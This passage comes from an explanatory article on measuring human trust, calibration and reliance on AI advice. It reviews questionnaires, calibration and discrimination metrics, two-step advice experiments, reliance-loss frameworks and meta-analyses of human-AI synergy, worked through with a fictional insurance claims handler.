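| Lai and colleagues' scale | 934 people in China | 10 | Instrumental trust (0.73), relational trust (0.86), transparency-grounded trust (0.87) |

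The alphas are mostly good, but some items are odd. One TILLMI item reads "I invest plenty of time developing and improving my prompts", which a person might do because they doubt the model. Another includes the phrase "the last word is always mine", and agreement with it is scored as trust when it could just as well be a sign of caution. De Duro and colleagues suspect that people responded mainly to the first half of that item, which mentions trusting the results overall. They also dropped the only item about competence and hallucinations because it did not belong clearly to either factor, and they argue that the remaining items carry the same information.

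TILLMI's two factors are hard to tell apart. They correlated at 0.94 in the final test, so nearly everyone who feels close to language models also scores high on what De Duro and colleagues call reliance. That factor is based on self-report, whereas elsewhere in this field "reliance" means observable behaviour.

Sun and colleagues began with 72 items, nine of which came from interviews and focus groups. Their affective factor includes the item "AI is my close friend", and their perceived-risk factor reuses four of Jian and colleagues' distrust items. The factor structure held in both China and the United States, but participants from the two countries with the same underlying level of trust tended to rate some items differently. A gap between the countries' average scores could therefore come partly from how people read the items.

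In Lai and colleagues' scale, the transparency items are conditional, such as "I would trust generative AI tools more if they could explain their outputs", so someone who does not trust these tools at all could strongly agree. When the researchers analysed the three factors together, people with higher transparency scores used AI less often and for fewer purposes, yet this factor makes up a third of the overall trust score.

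Their interviews also suggest that people may trust the same tool for one job and not for another, which any overall score leaves out. One participant had few worries about accuracy when AI wrote fiction but was much more sceptical of AI-generated news. People asked about "generative AI tools" have to decide for themselves which job to think about.

### Calibration and discrimination

A trust score of 5 out of 7 cannot be too high or too low by itself, because the system has no score on the same scale. To find out whether trust is calibrated, evaluators can ask users what percentage of a system's answers they think are right. If users say 80% and the true figure is 65%, they overestimate the system by 15 percentage points:

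gap = average belief − accuracy = 80 − 65 = 15

Evaluators can also ask people how likely each answer is to be right. For example, a developer could estimate the chance that an agent's change works before anyone has checked it. These estimates let evaluators measure *discrimination*, which is whether people give more credence to right answers than to wrong ones.

Suppose the insurance company's assistant makes 20 recommendations, of which 13 are right. Three claims handlers estimate the chance that each one is right.

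| | Average belief for the 13 right ones | Average belief for the 7 wrong ones | Average for all 20 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0 |
| Omar | 79% | 39% | 65% | 0 |
| Erik | 94% | 54% | 80% | 15 points |

Nadia and Omar both have a gap of zero, but Nadia gives every recommendation the same 65%, so she can't tell which ones to check. Erik overestimates the assistant, but if he has time to check only seven files and picks the ones he doubts most, he will probably catch more mistakes than Nadia. Telling Erik the assistant's overall accuracy might also correct his gap, but it would not help Nadia, who already knows it.

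The simple gap has another weakness, which is that errors in opposite directions cancel out. A person might be 90% confident in half of the answers, of which 60% are right, and 40% confident in the other half, of which 70% are right. Their average belief and the system's accuracy are both 65%. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) avoids this by sorting answers into groups with similar confidence and averaging the size of the gap in each:

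ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. This person's ECE is 30 points, but Nadia's is zero, so ECE does not detect a lack of discrimination either.

A common measure of discrimination is the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that someone gives a randomly chosen right answer more credence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties usually counting as half. Perfect discrimination gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5, which is also what Nadia would score.

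### What models know and what people think they know

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used both measures to compare people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. In the first experiment, 122 people saw questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

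A chatbot does not normally display its confidence, so the researchers calculated it. For the multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model assigned to its chosen letter. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

| AUC | Model's confidence | People's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
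| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling the models' right answers from wrong ones. The models' explanations conveyed little of the information the models had about which answers were doubtful. People's confidence was also less well calibrated than the models' own. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models.

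Some of that overestimation may come from the choice of questions. The researchers selected questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, which left the models right on only 50% to 63% of them, so a person who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have been too confident. The selection does not explain why participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their lack of expertise might. When they chose a different answer from the model's on the multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

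In a second experiment, another 179 people saw answers that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure" and came with a long explanation, a short one or none. People's confidence closely followed the wording. It also rose with length, although longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation.

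Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching a model's wording to its confidence. They kept only the cases in which a person had happened to see "not sure" for a low-confidence answer, "somewhat sure" for a middling one or "sure" for a high-confidence one. In these cases, people's calibration and discrimination improved, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not. People who don't know the subject can learn that an answer is doubtful without knowing a better one. In ordinary life they might look it up or ask someone, but the experiment did not test this.

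In Li and Aral's experiment with 4,927 people in the US, some features also changed trust without making it more accurate. References increased trust in AI search results as much when they were invalid or invented as when they were valid. Coloured highlighting of how confident the AI was lowered trust, even when some passages were marked as high-confidence. Honest signals of uncertainty may therefore work better in some forms than in others.

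No later study seems to have repeated Steyvers and colleagues' comparison using current models and their users. More recent work has examined the models' own calibration. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models stated 88% confidence on average, while 79% of their answers were right, and that they were more overconfident on harder questions. A user who took these confidence levels at face value would overestimate the models' accuracy by nine percentage points on average.

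*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that the AUC of models' confidence on realistic factual questions is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. It calculates that a model with an AUC of 0.71 that gets 25% of its answers wrong could cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, but would also have to withhold 52% of its correct ones. Even users who knew exactly how confident a model was in each answer would therefore have to doubt many correct answers to avoid most of the wrong ones.

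### Are trust scores worth collecting?

The main argument against trust scores is that they are poor predictors of what people do. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust in automation and dependence on it. On average, the correlation between the two across people was "quite low", meaning that people who trusted automation more did not necessarily use it more.

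People can rely more on a source they trust less. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview and think-aloud study, students trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more. They judged the experts to be more knowledgeable but found AI socially easier to turn to. A university that surveyed only trust might mistakenly conclude that its students were using AI cautiously.

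How strongly trust is linked to reliance may depend on what people are asked. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that, in earlier studies, people's general tendency to trust did not predict their reliance on AI. McGrath and colleagues found that people's tendency to trust other people was unrelated to their trust in a self-driving car, a shopping assistant or a medical app. *Adjust for Trust* instead asks people after each decision how much they trust a particular assistant, and relates their answer to what they do on the next decision.

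Trust in a specific system does correlate with some behaviour. In Li and Aral's study, people who trusted AI search results more clicked more and spent less time evaluating them. McGrath and colleagues found that trust scores strongly predicted whether people intended to use a system. This is weaker evidence, because participants answered both sets of questions within a few minutes about an imaginary situation, and saying "I would follow the system's recommendation" is nearly the same as saying they trust it. Sun and colleagues found a correlation of 0.44 between trust and how often people said they used generative AI, but frequent use may lead to trust as well as result from it.

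Attitudes matter most when people can refuse a system. A claims handler who never opens the assistant can't accept wrong advice or reject right advice from it, so behavioural measures of reliance yield no data. A questionnaire might show that the handler considers the assistant deceptive, or that they trust it well enough but find it slow, and the company would need a different remedy in each case.

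*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures of competent AI use, says that a high or low trust score alone cannot establish good judgement, which also depends on whether trust changes with evidence about the system's performance. If handlers' trust fell after an update, the company would have good reason to interview them, because they might have become needlessly suspicious of an unfamiliar design or might have noticed that the new version gets more dates wrong.

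## How is appropriate reliance on AI advice measured?

Trust scores do not measure what people do with a particular piece of advice, and people's own reports of how much they rely on a system are only a rough guide. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice was only 0.43, which means self-reports explained about 18% of the variance.

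Researchers measure reliance by looking at people's decisions. *Appropriate reliance* means following a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. *Over-reliance* means accepting wrong advice, and *under-reliance* means rejecting right advice. Researchers disagree about which decisions to count, so they can get very different figures from the same data.

### Decide, see the advice, decide again

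Suppose Priya, a claims handler at the insurance company, pays a fraudulent claim after the assistant recommended paying it. Her final decision does not show whether the assistant misled her or she was about to pay the claim anyway.

The usual solution is a two-step experiment. Priya first reads the claim and gives her own answer, often with a confidence rating. She then sees the assistant's recommendation and either keeps her answer or changes it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, took this design from older research on how people use advice from other people. If Priya switches from "refuse" to "pay" after seeing a recommendation to pay, the advice is the likely reason, although a second look at the file might also have changed her mind.

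Most experiments on appropriate reliance now use two or more steps. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 used this design. Four showed people the advice immediately, including some that tried both designs.

Showing the advice at once is closer to how people normally use AI. A search engine puts its AI summary above the results, and the insurance company would probably put the recommendation at the top of the file. But researchers then can't see what the person would have decided without the advice. They can add a comparison group that works without AI, which shows how the advice changes results on average but not which decisions it changed. Schemmer and colleagues also suggest using data from people who worked alone to predict what each participant would have answered without advice, though these predictions will sometimes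 be wrong.

A drawback of the two-step design is that deciding first can change how people respond to advice. Schemmer and colleagues cite research in which it reduced over-reliance. People who have already committed to an answer may also give good advice too little weight. A two-step experiment could therefore make Priya look more independent than she is on an ordinary working day. The design would be realistic if the company made its handlers record their own decision before seeing the assistant's.

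The design also works with chatbots. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 420 students answered questions and rated their confidence. Most then discussed the questions with an AI assistant before updating their answers, while some saw only a written hint. For the last round, the researchers picked the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant argued for a wrong answer. A lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain why a student would give up such an answer.

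### One hundred claims

Suppose Priya decides whether to pay each of 100 claims, first alone and then with the assistant's advice. When the assistant agrees with her, she keeps her answer.

| Priya's first answer | Assistant's advice | Claims | After seeing the advice | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | Keeps all 50 answers | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | Switches on 21, keeps 9 | 21 |
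| Right | Wrong | 12 | Switches on 6, keeps 6 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Keeps all 8 answers | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | | 77 |

Priya was right on 62 claims by herself and the assistant was right on 80. With its advice, her accuracy rose to 77%:

final accuracy = (50 + 21 + 6) / 100 = 77%

Researchers could describe her reliance in several ways.

| Measure | What it counts | Priya's result |
|---|---|---|
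| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the advice, out of all decisions | 85 of 100 (85%) |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the assistant's answer, out of all first answers that differed from it | 27 of 42 (64%) |
| Over-reliance, traditional | Wrong advice that matches the final answer, out of all wrong advice | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Under-reliance, traditional | Right advice that differs from the final answer, out of all right advice | 9 of 80 (11%) |
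| Relative AI reliance | Cases that end right, out of those with a wrong first answer and right advice | 21 of 30 (0.70) |
| Relative self-reliance | Cases that end right, out of those with a right first answer and wrong advice | 6 of 12 (0.50) |

The agreement fraction does not measure how much the assistant's advice influenced the user. Priya ended up agreeing with the assistant on 85 claims, but she had already agreed with it on 58 of them before seeing its advice.

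Two medical experiments show how much this can matter. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) compared radiologists reading knee scans with orthopaedists looking for spinal fractures on X-rays. The doctors' final answers matched the AI's advice 71% of the time for the knee scans and 72% for the X-rays. But the radiologists changed only 6% of their answers after seeing the advice, while the orthopaedists changed 24%. The X-ray experiment involved seven doctors and 12 images, so its figures are rough, but the difference is large.

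The switch fraction leaves out cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, but it counts Priya's 21 good switches and six bad ones alike. If the fraction rose after a redesign, a company could not tell from this figure alone whether reliance had improved.

For decisions about amounts, researchers often use the *weight of advice*, which measures how far a person moves towards the advice:

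weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

If Priya estimates a repair at £1,000, the assistant estimates £2,000 and she settles on £1,300, the weight of advice is 300/1,000, or 0.3. She would also score 0.3 if she moved away from the advice, to £700, because the formula ignores the direction of the change. If the advice equals her first estimate, the score is undefined because the formula divides by zero. For a yes-or-no decision, the score can only be 0 or 1, so it records only whether she switched. The weight of advice also does not measure whether the advice was good.

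### Three views of what is appropriate

Raees and Papangelis sort the studies they reviewed into three views of appropriate reliance: traditional (ten studies), appropriateness (ten) and dominance (two). The table shows how each view describes every possible sequence of answers and how many of Priya's claims fit each sequence.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Claims | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
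|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 50 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 21 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 9 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
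| Right | Wrong | Right | 6 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

On the *traditional view*, reliance is appropriate whenever people accept right advice or reject wrong advice in their final answer. Researchers can use this view even when people see the advice before answering, because it doesn't require a first answer. But it counts 14 cases of over-reliance for Priya, although in eight of them she had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. Another handler might make all 14 mistakes before seeing the advice and reject the other six pieces of wrong advice. That handler would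 also have an over-reliance rate of 70%, although the assistant had never misled them.

The traditional rate is still useful to a company that employs Priya to catch the assistant's errors. She let 14 of 20 through, and a wrongly refused claim hurts the customer just as much if she would have refused it without the assistant's advice. The rate measures how well she works as a safeguard, but not how often the assistant misled her.

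For yes-or-no decisions, accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice both give the right answer. If researchers combine them into one rate of appropriate reliance, that rate equals final accuracy, which for Priya is 77%. She could raise it to 80% by always following the assistant's advice, but she would then never catch its mistakes.

A combined score can also rise when people get no better at rejecting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without them (40.0%). The paper warns against treating the overall gain as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

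Schemmer and colleagues introduced the *appropriateness view*, which counts only cases in which the person and the AI initially disagree and one of them is right. It pairs two measures, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, both ideally 1, although Schemmer and colleagues do not expect anyone to reach that ideal. They call reliance appropriate overall if the person with AI does better than either the person or the AI alone.

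They used the two rates to test whether explanations help. In their experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task at which people do little better than chance. Some saw only the AI's verdict, and others also saw the words that had influenced it. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them.

| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighted words |
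|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 30% | 39% |
| Relative self-reliance | 72% | 69% |

The highlighted words made people more likely to accept correct advice, though the evidence for this was borderline. The small fall in relative self-reliance could easily be due to chance.

People who saw only the verdict seem mostly to have stuck to their own opinion. They kept their first answer 72% of the time when the AI was wrong and 70% of the time when it was right. Schemmer and colleagues conclude from the 72% that these people were good at recognising wrong advice, but the 70% makes this doubtful. With the highlighted words, people kept their answer 69% of the time when the AI was wrong and 61% when it was right, so they may have been slightly better at telling the two apart. Relative self-reliance can be high because people are discerning or because they are stubborn, and only the rate at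 which they keep their answer when the AI is right helps to show which.

The *dominance view* concerns whether technology's influence over people's decisions is good or bad for them. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, call harmful influence automation bias and helpful influence algorithm appreciation. This view classifies all eight sequences, including those in which the AI only confirms what the person already thinks. When Priya corrects a mistake by following the assistant, this counts as "beneficial over-reliance" under the dominance view, although most other researchers use "over-reliance" only for errors.

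Advice can affect people even when it does not change their answer. If the assistant agrees with one of Priya's mistakes, she may become surer of it and stop looking for evidence against it. Campagner and colleagues therefore include changes in confidence in their score for appropriate reliance. It counts cases where the person and the AI are both right and the person becomes more confident, and cases where both are wrong and the person becomes less confident. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance leave out this influence. But the score also gives Priya credit for a wrong decision if she becomes less sure of it, and none for a right decision she was already certain of.

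These differences make published figures hard to compare, because the term "over-reliance rate" alone doesn't show which calculation was used. Priya's traditional over-reliance rate is 14 of 20, or 70%. Counting only the cases in which she started with the right answer gives 6 of 12, or 50%. Raees and Papangelis also give a formula that divides those six cases by all 42 initial disagreements, which comes to 14%.

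### Following too often, or at the wrong times

Priya was less accurate than the assistant, which suggests that she should follow it more. But her traditional over-reliance rate is 70% and her under-reliance rate only 11%, which suggests that she should follow it less. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that such apparent contradictions arise because the usual definition mixes up two problems: following advice too often or too rarely, and following it in the wrong cases.

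To separate them, Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. For Priya, this is 27 of 42, or 64%. Over-reliance means following the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker would, and under-reliance means following it less often.

The next step is to work out how well someone could have done with the same first answers and the same advice. Someone who always knew which side to choose would have followed the assistant on the 30 claims where only it was right, and kept Priya's answer on the 12 where only she was right:

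best possible = 50 + 30 + 12 = 92

This person would follow the assistant in 30 of the 42 disagreements, or 71%, so Priya follows it slightly too rarely. Now suppose that someone had to follow the assistant exactly as often as Priya, 27 times, but could choose the best 27 claims for it. They would get 27 of the 30 right, and all of the 12:

best at Priya's rate = 50 + 27 + 12 = 89

The difference between these two results is the *reliance loss*, which comes from following advice too often or too rarely. The difference between 89 and Priya's actual result is the *discrimination loss*, which comes from misjudging when to follow it:

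reliance loss = 92 − 89 = 3

discrimination loss = 89 − 77 = 12

Most of Priya's lost accuracy therefore comes from misjudging when to follow the assistant. She needs to learn where it tends to fail, for example on handwritten dates. Telling her to trust it more or less overall would not address this.

This calculation uses hindsight, whereas the ideal decision-maker in Guo and colleagues' framework knows only how likely each side is to be right given the information available. If nothing in the files indicated which disagreements the assistant had got right, the best policy would be to follow it every time, because it was right in 30 of the 42. The ideal rate would then be 100% instead of 71%. Schemmer and colleagues similarly argue that people can learn to spot an AI's errors only if the errors follow a pattern.

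Researchers rarely know exactly how much a person could have worked out, because every file or text is different. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper and a lower limit. The upper limit uses hindsight, as in Priya's case. For the lower limit, they group similar cases and find the best policy for each group.

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three earlier experiments and reached some conclusions that differed from the original ones. In one experiment, Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from a law-school admission test with help from an AI. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues agree that people followed the AI too often, but found that this lowered their performance only slightly. Nearly all the loss came from following it on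 the wrong questions. They suggest designing explanations to show where an AI is likely to fail, instead of adjusting people's general level of trust.

Fogliato and colleagues compared the two designs directly in another experiment, in which people predicted whether criminal defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, while others made their own first. Accuracy did not clearly differ between the two groups. In Guo and colleagues' reanalysis, people who decided first had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss. Making people decide first may therefore bring how often they follow the AI's advice closer to the right rate, without helping them choose which advice to follow.

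The framework also allows for some mistakes being more serious than others. Ordinary rates count a wrong decision about a £50 claim the same as one about a £50,000 claim. Guo and colleagues instead measure losses in the units of the task's reward, such as money. Their method also assigns only a small loss to following the AI too often when the person and the AI are about equally likely to be right.

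Campagner and colleagues object that Guo and colleagues' definition ignores the rejection of wrong advice, which is half of appropriate reliance. This is a fair criticism of the reliance rate on its own, since a person could rely on the AI at the ideal rate and still follow every piece of wrong advice. It is less fair to the whole framework, because the discrimination loss increases each time a person fails to reject wrong advice that could have been spotted.

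Guo and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Discrimination loss does not show whether Priya misjudges the assistant or herself, and the two errors would need different remedies. The framework also requires the final answer to be either the person's or the AI's, so it cannot handle a repair estimate between the two.

### When people can say "I don't know"

All of these measures except agreement, switching and the weight of advice need a correct answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral questions may not have one. If someone asks a chatbot whether to move back home to look after a parent, researchers can observe whether the advice changed the person's mind but not whether it should have. Raees and Papangelis add that text from generative AI often has no single correct version. If Priya asks the assistant to draft a letter, keeps two paragraphs and rewrites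 the third, she has neither accepted nor rejected its advice.

Most of these measures also assume people have to choose an answer. At work, Priya could admit she does not know and pass the file to a colleague. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people to test how having AI available affects their willingness to admit they do not know.

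Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers deliberately chose questions that the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. They gave some participants access to the model's answers and compared this group with one that had no AI, so they did not need to record a first answer from each person.

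In the first experiment, participants could ask the model each question directly, but it failed to respond to about 10% of requests. In the next three, they could choose to see answers that the researchers had saved from the model. In the fifth, the saved answers appeared automatically. The last three experiments also tested the effect of financial incentives. Some participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing if they declined to answer.

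The table shows how often people declined to answer. The researchers counted blank answers, random typing and replies such as "I don't know" as declining.

| Experiment | No money at stake, without AI | No money at stake, with AI | Money at stake, without AI | Money at stake, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI | 36% | 6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| 1b: saved answers | 44% | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |
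| 2: confidence ratings added | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: reminders about the money | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: advice shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

When AI advice was available, people almost stopped answering "I don't know", even when they had not asked for the advice. Many people now see unrequested AI advice in search engines. In experiments 3 and 4, money made people with AI slightly more willing to say they didn't know, but they still did so far less often than people without it.

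People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. When no money was at stake in the last three experiments, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and those with it answered 9.2% correctly. The AI must therefore have replaced many answers that would have been right, as well as leading people to guess when they would otherwise have declined. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence was 30% without AI and 76% with it.

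Marcoccia and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on advice from other people. Participants typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate (a weight of advice of about 0.33), although moving further would have made them more accurate.

Paying people for accuracy made them more careful. In experiment 2, they asked for the AI's answer on an average of 4.9 of the six questions, down from 5.4, and those with AI got 17% of the questions right instead of 10%. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that people with AI could still use their own judgement but were less willing to. The stakes were only a few cents, so larger ones might have had a greater effect.

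Relative self-reliance would miss part of this problem because it includes only cases in which the person starts with the right answer. Under the appropriateness view, it would therefore not count as over-reliance when someone who would have said "I don't know" instead accepts a wrong answer. The change could matter a great deal, because a handler who admits to being unsure gives a colleague the chance to make the right decision, and that chance is lost if the handler confidently accepts bad advice.

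The way researchers ask questions can also affect how often people decline to answer. Without AI or monetary incentives, 17% of answers in experiment 2 were "I don't know", compared with 32% to 44% in the other experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that asking people to rate their confidence encouraged them to guess, and dropped the ratings from later experiments.

It is less clear that the participants behaved unreasonably. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people cannot have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was nearly always wrong. But the participants did not know that the researchers had chosen the questions because the tool got them wrong. Many would have remembered chatbots being right about similar things, and the researchers found that several newer models often answered all but the hardest question correctly. People relied on the AI far too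 much judging by the results, but at least some of that reliance may have been reasonable given what they could have known, which is the standard Guo and colleagues recommend.

The experiments also cannot show how often AI does this kind of harm in everyday use. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether advice that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers by as much. If it does, many of the extra answers would be correct, and the reduction could be an improvement.

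## When do people and AI make better decisions together?

With the assistant's advice, Priya got 77 of her 100 claims right, more than the 62 she got right alone but fewer than the assistant's 80.

### Augmentation and synergy

*Augmentation* means that people with AI do better than people alone. *Synergy*, which many papers call complementarity, means that they do better than either people or AI alone. Priya and the assistant therefore achieved augmentation but not synergy.

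Researchers can test for synergy only if they also test the AI alone on the same cases. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) show why in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, citing an experiment in which Cabrera and colleagues used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
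| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People working with the AI were less accurate than the AI alone on the hotel reviews, but more accurate than it on the birds. Without the AI-alone scores, the hotel reviews would look like the greater success, because AI raised people's accuracy by 14 points there and by only 9 on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust an AI's answer to it.

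Augmentation can still be the right goal. The law may require a person to make the final decision, or people may catch rare mistakes so harmful that preventing them justifies a small loss in average accuracy.

Outside experiments, an organisation usually sees only how its people and AI perform together. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) notes that measuring how people would have done alone can be expensive, since a senior engineer might have to repeat a whole task without AI.

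*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) works out mathematically when synergy is possible. Its central point is that each side has to correct the other's mistakes. The calculation is simple if a person never changes an answer that the AI agrees with. Priya rightly overruled the assistant on 6 claims and wrongly overruled it on 9. She rightly switched to its answer on 21 claims and wrongly switched on 6.

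gain over the assistant alone = 6 − 9 = −3

gain over Priya alone = 21 − 6 = 15

Synergy requires both results to be positive. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi also found what they call a "dominance trap", in which an AI is so much more accurate than the people using it that they stop correcting it.

### What hundreds of experiments found

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (augmentation), but there was no synergy, which would have required them to do better than both people alone and AI alone.

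In October 2026, the same researchers published a much larger analysis of experiments with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers. The agents will keep adding new studies as they appear.

| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
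| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Effects | 370 | 1,955 |
| People with AI compared with people alone | g = 0.64 | g = 0.53 |
| People with AI compared with the better of people alone and AI alone | g = −0.23 | g = −0.35 |
| Effects used in that last comparison | 370 | 171 |

An effect is one comparison from an experiment, and an experiment can contribute several. Hedges' *g* puts them all on one scale:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

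M₁ is the average score of people with AI, M₂ is the average score they are compared with, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary. J is slightly below 1 and corrects for the overestimation of effects in small samples. If people average 75 points with AI and 70 without it, and the standard deviation is 10, g is about 0.5. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

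In the 2026 analysis, people working with AI did better than people alone by a medium-sized margin (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). They did worse than whichever was better alone, people or AI, by a smaller but also clear margin (95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

These averages come from very different numbers of experiments. Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone, and they may differ from the rest, so they don't show that people using AI in the other experiments would also have done worse than the AI alone. The loss may also look slightly larger than it is, because choosing the better of two measured scores tends to favour whichever was raised by chance.

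Results also varied widely. I², the estimated share of the variation between results that is not due to chance in who took part, was 92.9% for augmentation and 93.8% for synergy. The average of −0.35 is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular hospital or insurer would lose accuracy by combining people with AI.

### What went with better results

Researchers look for reasons for this variation by comparing groups of experiments that differ in some feature, called a *moderator*. The most important moderator in the 2024 analysis was whether people or the AI did better alone. Combining them produced synergy when people did better alone (g = 0.46). When the AI did better alone, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54), though still much better than people alone.

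The type of task also mattered. People and AI together did worse than the better of the two working alone when choosing between fixed options (g = −0.27). When creating something, such as a text or an image, they did slightly better (g = 0.19), but that gain could be due to chance.

The 2026 analysis again found that people gained more from AI when it outperformed them. Augmentation and synergy were also greater when people and AI handled different parts of a task. For example, the insurance company might let the assistant extract dates and amounts from a file while Priya judges whether the customer's story is plausible.

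Explanations were associated with greater gains over people alone in the 2026 analysis, but made no clear difference in the 2024 one. The researchers tested whether many features of the experiments affected these gains without correcting for the number of tests, and the features overlap. For example, if experiments with explanations also tended to recruit experts, the analysis could not show which had helped.

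Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, offer another reason for the poor results. They re-examined the 74 papers from the 2024 analysis and found that a typical study gave people about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only 10 papers included conditions in which people learned the correct answers.

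When people received both explanations and the correct answers, the average effect was positive (g = 0.30), although the margin of error included zero. When they received explanations without the correct answers, the average effect was clearly negative (g = −0.31). People who never learn which answers were wrong have little chance to learn which explanations to doubt.

None of the studies randomly assigned who received the correct answers, so something else could explain the difference. The finding about combining explanations with correct answers rests on just 24 effects. idw's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026) adds that nobody yet knows how the findings apply to generative AI. Learning from results may also be harder at work than in an experiment. Priya might wait months to hear that a claim was fraudulent, and might never hear that she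 had refused an honest one.

### Can AI agents do a meta-analysis?

The agents that carried out the 2026 analysis followed citations from an initial set of papers to 15,495 records. They shortlisted 2,403 based on titles and abstracts, then read the full papers and kept 420. A mistake at any stage can affect the final averages. An agent might miss a relevant study, confuse a group that worked with AI with one that worked alone, or copy the wrong number.

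The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage themselves and had an agent built on another company's model check 30 papers per stage. The agent agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers. Most of the disagreements on full papers occurred because it could not access the text. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

That is reassuring, but even with no errors found in 30 papers, up to about 10% of all the papers could still contain errors. Two models can also misread the same table in the same way. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* reports cases in which AI tools left out results or invented numbers when extracting data. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that the analysis needs larger, independent checks.

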